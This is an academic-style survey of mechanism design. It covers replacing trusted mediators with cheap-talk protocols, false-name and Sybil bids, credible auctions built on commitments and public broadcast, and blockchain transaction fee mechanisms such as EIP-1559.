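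Each of the three players gets a random bit and then declares itself good or bad. A player who declares itself good also names a bit. The round succeeds if two good players name the same bit, but if they both hold the same bit, they must name that one. If the round succeeds, the good players who named the agreed bit get 1 and everyone else gets 0. If it fails, good players get 0 and bad players get 16.

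This is easy with a mediator. The players report their bits, the mediator tells everyone the majority bit, and they all declare themselves good and name that bit, so each gets 1. A player who lies to the mediator and declares itself bad gets 0, because the other two still name the same bit.

Without a mediator, the players need a conversation that leaves two honest players in agreement even if the third lies. This is the Byzantine generals problem, which three players can't solve. In any conversation, one of them can make the other two fail to agree with probability at least 1/6. By doing so and declaring itself bad, that player earns at least 16/6 (about 2.67) on average, compared with 1 for honesty. So no conversation gives even an ε-equilibrium for ε below 1. Four players don't have this problem, since they can agree despite one liar.

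The usual proofs about agreement assume that chance determines which players are faulty. Here players choose whether to cheat, so the game must reward cheating exactly when agreement fails. Replacing each of the three players with a group of up to k + t players extends the result to larger coalitions.

*Minority-proof cheap-talk protocol* (Heller, 2010) reaches a similar limit in game theory. It constructs a protocol that withstands any coalition of fewer than half the players, and shows that in general no protocol can withstand a coalition of half the players.

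### When messages can take any length of time

In 2007 Abraham and colleagues left open what happens if there is no limit on how long messages take to arrive. In *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2019), Abraham, Dolev and colleagues found that players can still replace the mediator, but need more honest players to do it.

| Players needed | What else the players need | Result | k if n = 7, t = 0 | k if n = 7, t = 1 |
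|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 4k + 4t | Nothing | Exact | 1 | 0 |
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | Approximate | 2 | 1 |
| n > 3k + 4t | A punishment strategy and known utilities | Exact | 2 | 0 |
| n > 2k + 3t | A punishment strategy that works against 2k + 2t players, and known utilities | Approximate | 3 | 1 |

When k is 0, the theorem doesn't rule out gains by even a single self-interested player. Geffner and Halpern (2021) proved in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that the first of these bounds is the best possible.

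The extra players are necessary because a player whose messages are late looks the same as one who has quit. The others must be able to finish without k + t players, and the missing ones may all be honest while the dishonest ones are still sending messages. The result may then leave out the missing players' inputs. In an auction, whoever controls the network can exclude B's bid by delaying B's messages.

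A mediator who closes the bidding before every bid has arrived has the same problem. Abraham and colleagues point out that a player can signal to whoever controls the message delays by sending itself an agreed number of empty messages. If A signals for B's bid of 8 to be delayed, A pays 5 even with a mediator, so this kind of auction has no robust equilibrium for the theorems to start from. A mediator who waits for every bid avoids this, but then one silent player can stop the sale.

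Players may also wait forever for a missing message. The two bounds that use a punishment strategy therefore rely on wills, which are instructions that an executor carries out if the conversation never ends. Players order the punishment in their wills, so a coalition gains nothing by stalling.

Threats raise a further difficulty, because carrying one out may hurt the player who made it. A person who threatens to destroy the world unless somebody hands over a dollar may get the dollar in a Nash equilibrium, although nobody should believe the threat. A sequential equilibrium rules out such threats because each player's strategy must remain its best choice even after somebody has deviated. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* proves that players can replace a mediator in a sequential equilibrium if n > 3k, or if n > 4k when messages have no time limit. The first bound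 requires four players to protect against one cheat, where earlier work needed five. In the proof, each coalition believes that any other players who departed from the protocol did so only in their messages to the coalition and are honest with one another. The coalition therefore believes it cannot disrupt the other players.

Designers can also make some centralised mechanisms, including some that use a bank, resilient to faulty players on a network, whether the planner is one of the machines on that network or only collects the payments.

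### Envelopes and ballot boxes

Running a protocol can itself help players collude. An honest player often has to send random strings, for example inside a commitment, and player A could choose its string to carry a hidden instruction to player B. Bidders who deal only with a trusted centre have no such channel. If A and B agree in advance that one of them will bid 0, they must choose which one without knowing whose value is higher. In a protocol, they could use the random strings to find out during the auction.

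Lepinski, Micali and shelat designed collusion-free protocols, which give a coalition no more opportunity to coordinate than it would have with a mediator. Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski used the same tools to reproduce a mediator exactly for players who don't form coalitions. Each equilibrium of their protocol corresponds to one with the mediator, and vice versa, so replacing the mediator creates no new equilibria. The protocol requires a punishment strategy.

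Both results rely on physical devices. Players seal their messages in identical opaque envelopes and put them in a ballot box that mixes them, so that nobody can tell whose is whose. As Abraham and colleagues report, Lepinski, Micali and shelat showed that software relying only on standard computational assumptions can't replace these devices. The protocols therefore suit people who can watch one another in a room better than they suit processes on a network. The guarantee also offers little protection if A and B can telephone each other.

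### One bidder with many names

All these bounds are stated in terms of players, but a network can count only processes. If A joins six honest players, the group of seven withstands a coalition of two under the first bound. If A then registers two more processes, A controls three of the nine, which violates the bound because 9 is not greater than 3 × 3. Under this bound, m honest players are safe only if A has fewer than m/2 processes. When t is 0, the two cryptographic bounds require only one process outside the coalition.

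Economists call a bid under an invented identity a false-name bid, and computer scientists call the use of many identities a Sybil attack. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes Sybil attacks from collusion. One person can use any number of identities, all serving the same interests, whereas colluding players usually have different interests.

In a plain Vickrey auction, false names are useless. An extra bid from A below 10 can only raise the price A pays, and one above 10 wins nothing that A wouldn't have won anyway. Pan and colleagues prove that the Vickrey auction is the only single-item rule with this property among those that have players report their values directly, always allocate the item, treat everyone alike, make honesty a dominant strategy and charge nothing to a player who values the item at 0.

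Part of the proof shows why lotteries fail. Suppose that the highest bidder doesn't always win, so that a crowd of lower bidders keeps some chance a between them, however large it grows. The highest bidder can join the crowd under a false name and get about a/n of the chance, where n is the number of bidders, and then do it again. To make each new name unprofitable, the rule must give the bidder a higher payoff without it than with it. These differences add up to a multiple of

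a/2 + a/3 + a/4 + …

This sum grows without limit, but no bidder can gain more than the item is worth to it, so the chance a must shrink to zero.

The theorem also rules out Cavallo's refunds in an open auction. Suppose D registers a second process that bids 0. For each of D's processes, the second-highest bid among the other bidders is 8. With five bidders, each process therefore receives 8/5 = 1.6, and D collects 3.2 instead of 2. With 20 processes, D would get almost 7 of the 8 that A pays. Players without a seller can therefore share the price in this way only if somebody checks who they are, as the registries do on the platform of Apt and colleagues, or makes each identity expensive.

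Relaxing the conditions allows other rules. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) explains that a first-price auction resists false names because an extra bid below the player's value can't beat an honest bid at that value, and an extra bid above it gains nothing if it wins. But honest bidding isn't a dominant strategy in this auction. Pan and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that a player not gain on average from false names when everyone else bids honestly under a single name. A lottery among the bidders above some threshold can meet it. The theorem no longer applies when many units are for sale, and *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (2026) proves that splitting a bid and its budget between identities doesn't benefit a bidder in a type of rising-price auction.

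The damage is greater when bidders want combinations of items. Suppose two items are for sale, and B values the pair at 8 and either item alone at 0. D values the pair at 3. B should win under the VCG mechanism, but D can register two processes and have each bid 8 for a different item. Their total of 16 beats B's 8. If either process were removed, the others could still achieve a total value of 8, the same as they get when it is present, so each process pays 8 − 8 = 0. D gets both items for free. Two separate players could also do this by colluding.

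Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) proved in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* that no combinatorial auction can both resist false-name bids and always reach an efficient outcome. According to *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019), under reasonable conditions an auction of m items that resists such bids can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the highest possible total value, which is a fifth with nine items.

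The VCG mechanism may do better in practice than this suggests, since false-name bidding is risky. If two rivals both split their bids as D does, their false bids can raise each other's prices. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) considers cautious bidders, who compare two options by their worst results in the cases where the results differ. If bids can only take certain values, such as whole numbers, these bidders don't use false names in harmful ways, and the VCG mechanism achieves the highest total value. This result may not apply to a bidder who has learned the others' bids.

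False names also threaten sales that spread through a network of buyers, like the chain of resales in which C buys the item and passes it on to A. Buyers can invite people they have made up. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) guards against this by ordering the buyers so that made-up ones can't change their creator's result. A variant gives buyers more reason to invite their neighbours but loses this protection.

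### Agents that duplicate themselves

False names can also distort random choices in a protocol. Suppose four processes pick one of themselves at random to announce the result. If one of them, A, poses as two, its chance of being picked rises from 1/4 to 2/5. Afek, Mansour and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of A-priori Information in Networks of Rational Agents*, studied when agents can do this undetected. They assumed that every agent would rather accept any valid result than have the protocol fail, and that the protocol fails if the others notice the duplication.

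Whether A gains by posing as two agents depends on what the agents know about the size of the network. If they know that there are four, they detect the cheating when they count five. Suppose they know only that there are four or five, each equally likely. Honesty gives A an average chance of (1/4 + 1/5)/2 = 0.225 of becoming leader. Posing as two gives it 2/5 if there are really four, but if there are five, the others count six and stop, so its average chance is 0.2 and honesty is still better. If there could also be six, honesty gives about 0.206 and posing as two about 0.244, so A cheats. In general, when all sizes from α to β are equally likely, choosing a leader fairly is an equilibrium only if β ≤ α + 1.

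Other tasks have equilibria even when agents are less certain of the network's size. In knowledge sharing, all the agents compute the same function of their private inputs, and nobody can predict anything about the result without knowing every input. Afek and colleagues found equilibria for this task when β ≤ 2α − 1, which ensures that no agent can make the network look twice its real size without exceeding the largest possible size, β. They prove that no equilibrium exists if the size has no upper limit. If the function has only two possible results, as in a shared coin toss to break a tie, an equilibrium exists for any range of sizes, provided all the sizes in it are equally likely.

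An auction doesn't fit the definition of knowledge sharing, since A can guess a lot about the result from its own bid of 10. But tie-breaking and the choice of an announcer depend on the number of players. A limited supply of identifiers can help, because an agent that invents one risks picking one already in use. *Reaching Distributed Equilibrium with Limited ID Space* (2018) studies how many agents must be known to exist for this risk to deter agents from duplicating themselves. On the platform of Apt and colleagues, the count of players is no more reliable than the registries' checks on who is joining.

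## Keeping an auctioneer who may cheat

A limit on the number of colluding players doesn't protect anyone if one party can invent players, and in a sale the seller usually has the most to gain from inventing bidders. The bidders can still let the seller run the auction if the rules make cheating unprofitable. This is a compromise between having a trusted centre and having no centre. The bidders don't have to compute anything together, and the seller keeps the item until the winner pays, which solves part of the enforcement problem that the platform of Apt and colleagues leaves open.

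### A price that the winner can't check

Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) show in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* that a seller can cheat even when the bidders are honest. In their example, A and C are the only bidders in a Vickrey auction, with values of 10 and 5. A should win and pay 5, but the seller has seen both bids and can charge 9. A has no reason to object, because a rival could have bid 9, and C knows only that it lost.

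Auctioneers do cheat like this. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer the full amount of his mailed bids, even when the next bid was much lower. It also cites a trade newsletter's report that companies running online advertising auctions raised their minimum prices after the bids came in.

Vickrey suggested in 1961 that a third party with no stake in the outcome could run the auction. But running an auction well takes effort, and auction houses such as Christie's and Sotheby's earn a commission that rises with the price. Concern for reputation deters a seller from cheating only if bidders eventually notice, and some important sales, such as the privatisation of a state-owned company, happen only once.

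### Deviations that no single bidder can detect

Akbarpour and Li assume that the seller talks to each bidder separately, as if by telephone. Each bidder observes its own conversation with the seller, whether it wins, and what it pays. A deviation from the promised rules is safe if everything a bidder observes always has an innocent explanation, meaning that the bidder could have observed the same thing under the rules if the other bidders had had some other set of values. In symbols, for every bidder i and every combination of types θ there must be types θ̂₋ᵢ for the others such that

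oᵢ(deviation, θ) = oᵢ(rules, (θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ))

where oᵢ is what bidder i observes. An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the seller more on average than following the rules.

The explanations for different bidders don't have to agree. When A pays 9, A's explanation is that somebody bid 9, while C's is that somebody bid more than 5. The two would uncover the fraud by sharing what they know, but in a larger auction every bidder would have to do the same. If A, B and C share everything they know and D doesn't, the seller can tell them that D bid 9.9.

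The seller can also change whom it contacts and in what order, which makes credibility harder to prove. Suppose a middleman passes a seller's price on to a buyer for a 10% commission. The middleman can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference without either side seeing anything unusual.

Public bidding would remove the problem, but bidders often want privacy, and sellers keep them apart to make collusion harder.

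### Static, strategyproof or credible

Akbarpour and Li study optimal auctions, which bring the seller the highest expected revenue. They assume that only the winner pays and that the bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, which must satisfy a mild condition called regularity. An optimal auction can then have any two of three properties, but not all three. One is that the auction is static, meaning that each bidder acts only once and without learning anything about the others.

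| Optimal auction | Static | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, with a reserve price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price, with a reserve price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending, with a reserve price | No | Yes | Yes |

In a static auction, the seller has all the bids before it sets the price. If A's bid of 10 could lead to a price of either 5 or 9, depending on the other bids, the seller would always charge 9. A static auction is therefore credible only if A's own bid fixes what A pays. The first-price auction meets this condition, and the seller can't get more than the highest bid. But A gains nothing by bidding its true value of 10, because it would pay 10 if it won, so the auction isn't strategyproof.

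In a strategyproof auction, the winner's price must depend on the other bids. The seller can be trusted to charge that price only if it doesn't know how much more the winner would pay. The ascending auction hides this from the seller because it ends as soon as B drops out at 8.

The seller could still pretend that B was bidding, but would risk losing the sale. Suppose every value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. When B drops out at 8, A's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 12. If the seller invents bids up to 9, A stays with probability 3/4, so the seller earns 6.75 on average instead of a certain 8.

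The general proof uses the fact that honest bidding remains each bidder's best reply to any safe deviation. The seller could therefore announce the deviation in advance as the official rule without changing anyone's behaviour. If the deviation earned more, the announced auction would earn more than the optimal one, which is impossible.

This argument works only if the seller has already set the reserve price that maximises its revenue. With values between 0 and 12, a seller who offers one bidder a price p earns p(12 − p)/12 on average, which is highest when p is 6. Suppose the seller had promised to sell at any price, and everyone except A dropped out at 3. A's value is then between 3 and 12. By inventing bids up to 6, the seller would earn 6 with probability 2/3, an average of 4 instead of 3. An ascending auction in which the seller promises always to sell to the highest bidder is therefore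 not credible. With the reserve of 6, neither C nor D would get the item if they were the only bidders.

The ascending auction is also slow. The number of rounds depends on how many prices are possible, and some advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds. Ferreira and Weinberg report that major advertising exchanges have moved from second-price to first-price auctions because their customers wanted more transparency. In a first-price auction, bidders have to guess how far below their value to bid.

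### When the seller's own cost is private

Even the first-price auction stops being credible if the bidders don't know what the item is worth to the seller. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, give an example with two bidders whose values are 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a seller whose cost is 0 or 0.7. A seller with a cost of 0 should set a reserve of 1, and the bidders then bid 1 or 5/3. A seller with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2.

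Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder offers 5/3. If the seller follows the rules, it can't get more than 5/3, whatever the second bidder does. Instead, it tells the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller sells to the first bidder at 5/3, so it gets 11/6 on average, or about 1.83. Each bidder believes it has met an ordinary seller with one of the two possible costs.

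The seller can also cheat by lowering the reserve. If nobody has met it so far, the seller can offer a slightly lower one to the last bidder, who doesn't know it is the last and bids as though it had rivals. When costs and values can lie anywhere in a range, one of these two deviations is profitable with probability 1. Bidders who expect them will bid less, so the seller loses by being unable to commit.

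Banchio and colleagues prove that no static auction is both optimal and credible in this setting. A seller limited to sealed bids can still credibly run a first-price auction if it sets the same allowed bids whatever its cost and may refuse to sell when the best bid is below that cost. This auction earns less than the optimum. The ascending auction remains both optimal and credible because the seller can go back to the first bidder, and so does better by letting the two bidders compete than by inflating the reserve for the second.

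Announcing the reserve price publicly also solves the problem, since the seller can no longer quote different reserves to different bidders. But the seller can still make a private deal with one bidder before the announcement. Banchio and colleagues show that the ascending auction withstands such a deal too.

### Commit, forward, reveal

Ferreira and Weinberg avoid the trilemma by assuming that the seller can't break a cryptographic commitment. Their deferred-revelation auction works as follows.

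1. Each bidder sends the seller a commitment to its bid, and the seller forwards all the commitments to all the bidders.
2. Each bidder opens its commitment to the seller, and the seller forwards the opened bids to everyone.
3. The highest opened bid wins and pays the second-highest or the reserve, whichever is greater. Everyone who didn't open a commitment pays a fine to the winner.

The seller can pose as any number of bidders, but it has to commit to the fake bids before it learns the real ones. If it also had to open all of its fake bids, each would act like a reserve price chosen in advance. The seller has already chosen the best reserve, so the fake bids wouldn't help it.

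Without the fine, the seller can choose which fake bids to open after seeing the real ones. Suppose it commits to bids of 9, 9.5, 10.5 and 11 under four invented names. Once A has opened its bid of 10, the seller opens the 9 and the 9.5, leaves the other two closed, and charges A 9.5 instead of 8. Stopping the auction whenever a bid stays closed would prevent this, but then any bidder that lost its connection could block the sale.

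Ferreira and Weinberg's smallest example has one real bidder, whose value is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An honest seller earns 1 on average. A dishonest seller commits to a fake bid of 2, opens it if the bidder values the item at 2, and otherwise hides it and sells at 1, for an average of 3/2. A fine of 1 for hiding a bid removes the gain. When the bidder's value is 1, the seller now earns nothing if it opens the fake bid, because the fake bid wins, and nothing if it hides the bid, because the fine equals the price. Its average is again 1. The winner would notice if the seller skipped the fine.

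The commitments must also be non-malleable, meaning nobody can turn a commitment to one bid into a commitment to a related bid. With some schemes, the seller could turn A's sealed bid into a sealed bid that is 1 lower without knowing either number, then open it after A opens its own.

Honest bidding is an ex post Nash equilibrium here, but not a dominant strategy. B could commit to a very large bid and plan to hide it only if it receives one particular commitment. A would then do best to send that commitment, whatever A's own value is.

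### How large the fine must be

If no bidder's value can exceed some limit, a fine just above the limit always works, because no sale can then earn enough to pay for a hidden bid. The difficult case is when values have no upper limit. What matters then is how often very high values occur, which economists measure with the virtual value

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f is the corresponding density. A distribution is α-strongly regular if φ rises by at least α whenever v rises by 1. The lower α is, the more common extreme values can be.

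When α is at least 1, extreme values are no more common than under an exponential distribution, and a fine equal to the optimal reserve price is enough for any number of bidders. In the example with values between 0 and 12, φ(v) is 2v − 12, so α is 2 and a fine of 6 is enough. The seller would then pay 12 in fines to gain 1.5 by hiding the bids of 10.5 and 11.

At the other extreme, when φ never falls but need not rise (α = 0), no fine deters cheating for some distributions. Suppose there is one bidder, whose value exceeds x with probability 1/x for every x above 1. A price of x sells with probability 1/x, so an honest seller earns 1 on average at any price. A dishonest seller commits to n fake bids, each n² times the one before, starting at n² times the fine. When the bidder opens its bid, the seller opens the fakes below it and leaves the rest unopened.

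For each of the n prices, the price times the probability that the bidder pays it is almost 1, so the bidder pays almost n on average. The seller pays fines only if the real bid exceeds the lowest fake one, which is so rare that the fines cost at most 1/n on average. With ten fake bids, the seller earns at least 9.8 on average instead of 1. A larger fine only leads the seller to raise the fake bids.

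When α is between 0 and 1, Ferreira and Weinberg's fine can limit the gain from cheating to an arbitrarily small fraction ε of revenue, but it can't remove the gain if there is more than one bidder. The fine can also be impractically large. With four bidders, α = 1/2 and ε = 1%, the fine they prove sufficient is 25,600 times the reserve price.

### Messages that everyone receives

The remaining gain comes from the seller's control of the messages. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2024) describes this with two bidders, A and B. While B is still waiting, the seller tells A that the commitments are complete and asks it to open its bid. After reading A's bid, the seller invents a bidder and sends B a commitment to A's bid plus the fine.

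Suppose A has bid 100, the fine is 10 and the fake bid is 110. If B's value is below 100, the seller opens everything and A wins at the honest price. If B's value is above 110, B pays 110 instead of 100, and the seller gains 10. If B's value is between 100 and 110, the seller has to hide the fake bid and pay the fine to B, so it loses 10.

The cheat is therefore profitable if B's value, given that it exceeds 100, probably also exceeds 110. If values exceed x with probability 1/x², for which α is 1/2, the chance that B's value exceeds 110 is (100/110)², or about 83%. With exponentially distributed values and the fine equal to the reserve, the chance is only about 37%. For distributions like the first, a larger fine only raises how much A must bid before the cheat becomes profitable.

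Chitra and colleagues have the bidders broadcast their commitments and openings, for example on a blockchain, and deposit the fine in advance. The seller can still insert messages under invented names, but it can't delete, delay or alter anyone else's. Everyone hears the announcement that bidding is over, so the seller can't ask A to open its bid while B still accepts commitments. Every fake bid is therefore independent of the real ones, and the seller can only choose whether to open it.

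With this change, the auction is exactly credible, with no ε, for every α above 0. With four bidders and α at 1/2, the sufficient deposit falls from 25,600 times the reserve price to 32 times, though it still grows with the number of bidders. The channel must also resist censorship, since a seller who controls which messages go into the next block can delete bids again.

| How values are distributed | Seller forwards the messages | Everyone broadcasts |
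|---|---|---|
| Values have a known upper limit | A fine above the limit is enough | The same |
| α is at least 1 | A fine equal to the reserve price is enough | The same |
| α is between 0 and 1 | Cheating may still bring a small gain | A large enough deposit removes the gain |
| α is 0 | For some distributions no fine is enough | The same |

Broadcasting doesn't help in the last row because the counterexample has only one real bidder, and a public message to one listener is the same as a private one. According to Chitra and colleagues, an earlier auction that combines commitments with a rising price is credible for every distribution. It takes a constant number of rounds on average, but the number has no upper limit.

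### Several winners

*Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) extends the broadcast auction to sales with several winners, where the groups of bidders who can win together form a matroid. This means that any part of an allowed group is also allowed, and if one allowed group is smaller than another, some member of the larger group can join the smaller one. Two examples are selling k identical items to bidders who want one each and selling tickets with a separate limit for each region.

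The seller can now also cheat by misstating what it has. It can announce k + 1 items when it owns only k, as long as one of its invented bidders wins the extra item. Ganesh and Zhang prove that the deposits used for a single item are still enough, even if the bidders' values come from different distributions. They also prove that the auction is not credible in general if the rule isn't a matroid or, when α is 1, if the deposit is any smaller.

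*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which customers buy divisible amounts of shared capacity, such as computing power in a building's network. It shows that the trilemma also applies to these markets when customers compete for the same capacity. Broadcasting or commitments restore credibility. Credibility also holds if the market is run by an operator who earns nothing from the payments, much as Vickrey proposed, but this guarantee fails if the operator has even a small ownership stake. Even with an independent operator, a supplier who receives a share of the payments can understate its capacity to raise the price.

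The operator gains little by cheating in the computed examples. Inventing customers raises its revenue by about 0.9–2.2% of the total value the market creates, and the subtler deviation behind the theorem raises it by at most 0.02%. Neither makes the allocation worse. These figures come from small networks built for the purpose, so they are weak evidence about a market with a few rich bidders, where the gap between the two highest bids can be large.

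### What the seller learns about the losers

A seller that runs the auction also learns things about the bidders that it could use later. In an ascending auction, for example, it sees the prices at which C and D drop out, although the price the winner pays depends only on when B drops out.

Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, ask whether a second-price auction can hide from the seller how far the losing values lie below the price. It can if the seller starts at the highest possible value and works down. Suppose bidders A, B, C and D have whole-number values from 0 to 10, and A wins ties. The seller asks each bidder whether its value is 10, then whether it is at least 9, and so on. A says yes at 10 and B says yes at 8, so A wins at a price of 8. The seller learns only that C's and D's values are below 8. But it learned A's value before it had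 the price, so it can charge A 10 by claiming that a rival also had a value of 10.

They prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the seller talks to each bidder privately, the procedure isn't random, and there are at least three bidders and three possible values. To see why, consider the first question from which the seller learns anything, and suppose it goes to bidder C. If two other bidders had the highest possible value, the price would be that value, and any lower value C might report would be below it. The seller isn't allowed to distinguish between those lower values, so the question can only establish whether C's value is the highest possible.

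If the answer is yes, the seller can work out C's honest replies to all later questions without asking them. It finishes the auction with the other bidders and, if C wins, charges the highest price the rules could have produced for C. This never lowers the seller's revenue and sometimes raises it. The theorem uses a weak form of credibility, which rules out only cheats that can't lose the seller money, and even this is incompatible with protecting the losers.

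### Choosing between the two

The bidders, or servers acting for them, can avoid this conflict by computing the outcome themselves, because nobody then needs to see the losing bids and the computation determines the price. This requires other assumptions.

| | Seller runs an ascending auction | Seller runs a deferred-revelation auction | Bidders or servers compute on hidden bids |
|---|---|---|---|
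| Rounds | One for each price step | Two | Usually more than two |
| Identities | Seller may invent bidders | Seller may invent bidders | Participants must know who holds the shares |
| Protection against cheating | The reserve is already optimal | The fine exceeds any gain from hiding bids | Enough participants are honest, often a majority |
| Who learns the losing bids | The seller | Everyone | Nobody, except for what the result reveals |

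Ferreira and Weinberg regard false identities as the decisive difference. A seller on the internet can register thousands of false bidders, so a protocol that relies on an honest majority may fail even if all the real bidders are honest. If a protocol instead needs every bidder's share, any one bidder can block the sale.

A seller who wants revenue and deals with anonymous bidders should therefore usually keep control of the auction. If there is time, the ascending auction is the safest choice, since it needs no cryptography or deposits and still works when the seller has a private cost. If there is time for only one round, a first-price auction with a publicly announced reserve suits experienced bidders. The deferred-revelation auction is better when bidders can't be expected to work out how far to shade their bids. It needs bidders who can afford the deposit and don't mind publishing their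 values, so it rules out sales like the recent spectrum auctions in Ireland, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland, where the auctioneer kept the losing bids secret even after the sale.

Hidden computation is the better choice when the participants know one another and secrecy from the seller or buyer matters more than speed. The Danish sugar-beet farmers, who wanted to hide their bids from Danisco, were in this position.

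Players also need to do the computing themselves when there is no seller. Suppose A, B, C and D only want to decide who gets an item they already share. Any revenue the auctioneer collects is money they lose, and an auctioneer who is honest only when charging the most profitable reserve price would sometimes leave the item with nobody.

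## Fee auctions run by a blockchain's block producers

Users of blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum bid for the limited space in each new block. The block's producer, a miner on Bitcoin or a validator on Ethereum, runs this auction. It sees the waiting bids, chooses which to include, and can add transactions of its own. The blockchain's software then uses the block's contents, which anyone can read, to calculate what each user pays.

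Unlike a seller who talks to each bidder privately, the producer therefore can't set the price directly, but it can change the price by changing what it puts in the block.

### A fake bid just under 8

Suppose a block has places for two winners, and A, B and C bid 10, 8 and 5. Each winner pays the highest losing bid, which the block also records so that the software can find the price. A and B each pay 5, and the producer earns 10. If the producer adds a fake bid of 7.99, the price rises to 7.99 and the producer earns 15.98. The producer pays nothing for the fake bid because it loses, and other users can't tell it from a real one.

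Chung and Shi (2021) point out in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* that the producer doesn't need a fake bid, because it can ask a losing bidder to bid more and share the proceeds with that bidder. If C bids 7.99, C still loses, and the producer has almost 6 more to split with C. A smart contract can enforce the deal. Users come and go and rarely know one another, but the big producers are easy to find, so researchers worry more about deals between producers and users than about deals among users.

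A first-price auction removes the gain from fake bids. Bitcoin uses this rule, and Ethereum used it until August 2021. But under it, A would bid just over 5 instead of 10 if it knew the others' bids.

### Three requirements

*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2021) sets out three goals for a fee auction. Users should have a dominant strategy, which in the simplest designs is to bid their true value. The producer should earn the most from its block by including the bids that the rules prescribe and adding none of its own. The producer and the users should have nothing to gain from a private agreement outside the blockchain.

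To test for side deals, Roughgarden adds up the utilities of the producer and all the users. Users' payments to the producer, open or secret, cancel out, but money that the protocol burns, or destroys, is lost to the group. Apart from the producer's small costs, the total is the value of the included transactions minus the burned money. A side deal is worthwhile if it raises this total above what the users and the producer would get by following some fixed bidding strategy.

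Chung and Shi's test is stricter than Roughgarden's because it rules out any deal that raises the joint utility of the producer and up to c users, even if the gain comes at other users' expense. C's agreement to bid 7.99 fails this test because C and the producer together gain almost 6, but it passes Roughgarden's because A and B lose exactly that amount.

### Burning the base fee

In August 2021, Ethereum adopted EIP-1559, which sets a minimum price, the base fee, for each block. The base fee depends only on earlier blocks. Ethereum aims for blocks that are half full. A completely full block raises the next base fee by 12.5%, an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, and other blocks change it in proportion. Six full blocks in a row, which take 72 seconds, roughly double it.

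On Ethereum, each user states a tip for the producer and a cap on the total payment. If the base fee is 6, a user with a tip of 1 and a cap of 10 pays 7, of which Ethereum burns 6 and the producer gets 1. If the base fee rises to 9.5, the user pays 10 and the producer gets 0.5. Producers also receive newly created currency for each block, whatever transactions it contains.

The producer has no reason to break the rules. One user's tip doesn't depend on the other transactions, so the producer earns the most by including the transactions with the highest tips. A fake transaction costs the producer the base fee and doesn't raise anyone else's payment.

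Bidding is simple for users when the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee and a small tip that covers the producer's costs. The base fee then acts as a posted price, and users can safely state their true value as their cap. But suppose the base fee is 4 and the block has only two places. C can tip up to 1, so B has to tip more than 1 without knowing how much C will tip. The users are back in a first-price auction, with tips as the bids.

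The group gains nothing from side deals because it can't change the base fee or avoid burning it. If the producer received the base fee instead, it could privately refund part of the fee, and the base fee would no longer work as a minimum price. Suppose the base fee is 6 and the block has an empty place. C, who values a place at 5, could pay 6 and privately get 2 back, so that C gains 1 and the producer gains 4. Burning part of the bids in a first-price auction wouldn't prevent side deals either, since A could bid almost nothing on the blockchain and pay the producer privately. Roughgarden notes that Ethereum could give the base fee to the producers of later blocks instead of burning it. The incentives would be the same, but producers' incomes would vary with demand.

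Roughgarden also considers a version in which the protocol fixes the tip. Truthful bidding is then always dominant, but in a full block the producer has no reason to prefer A's transaction to C's. If the producer picks B and C, A will offer it a private payment for C's place.

| Auction | Truthful bidding is best | Producer follows the rules | No gain from a side deal (Roughgarden's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
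| First-price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest losing bid sets the price | Yes | No | Yes |
| EIP-1559, full block | No | Yes | Yes |
| EIP-1559 with a fixed tip, full block | Yes | Yes | No |
| EIP-1559, room for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

About 2.3% of the blocks that Ethereum produced between 1 January and 5 February 2024 were full (5,840 of 256,595), according to *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024). Blocks fill up when demand jumps, which is when a place in a block is worth the most.

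### Why no rule works for a full block

Chung and Shi proved that if a block has a limited number of places, no auction that ever accepts a transaction can both make truthful bidding a dominant strategy and withstand deals between the producer and a single user. The theorem also covers auctions that choose winners at random.

The proof for auctions without randomness first shows that the producer must earn nothing. When truthful bidding is dominant, a winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Raising the bid further doesn't change this payment, so it can't change the producer's income either, or the user and producer could gain by agreeing on whichever bid earned the producer more. The income also can't jump by some amount Δ when a bid crosses the winning threshold. If it did, a user whose value was within Δ of the threshold could bid across it, lose less than Δ, and share the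 producer's gain. No user's bid therefore affects the producer's income, so it stays the same if the users lower their bids to zero one at a time. Nobody pays anything once all bids are zero, so the producer's income must be zero for the original bids too.

This holds even if space is unlimited, which is why EIP-1559 has to burn the base fee. Without burning, an auction can meet both conditions only if it charges users nothing.

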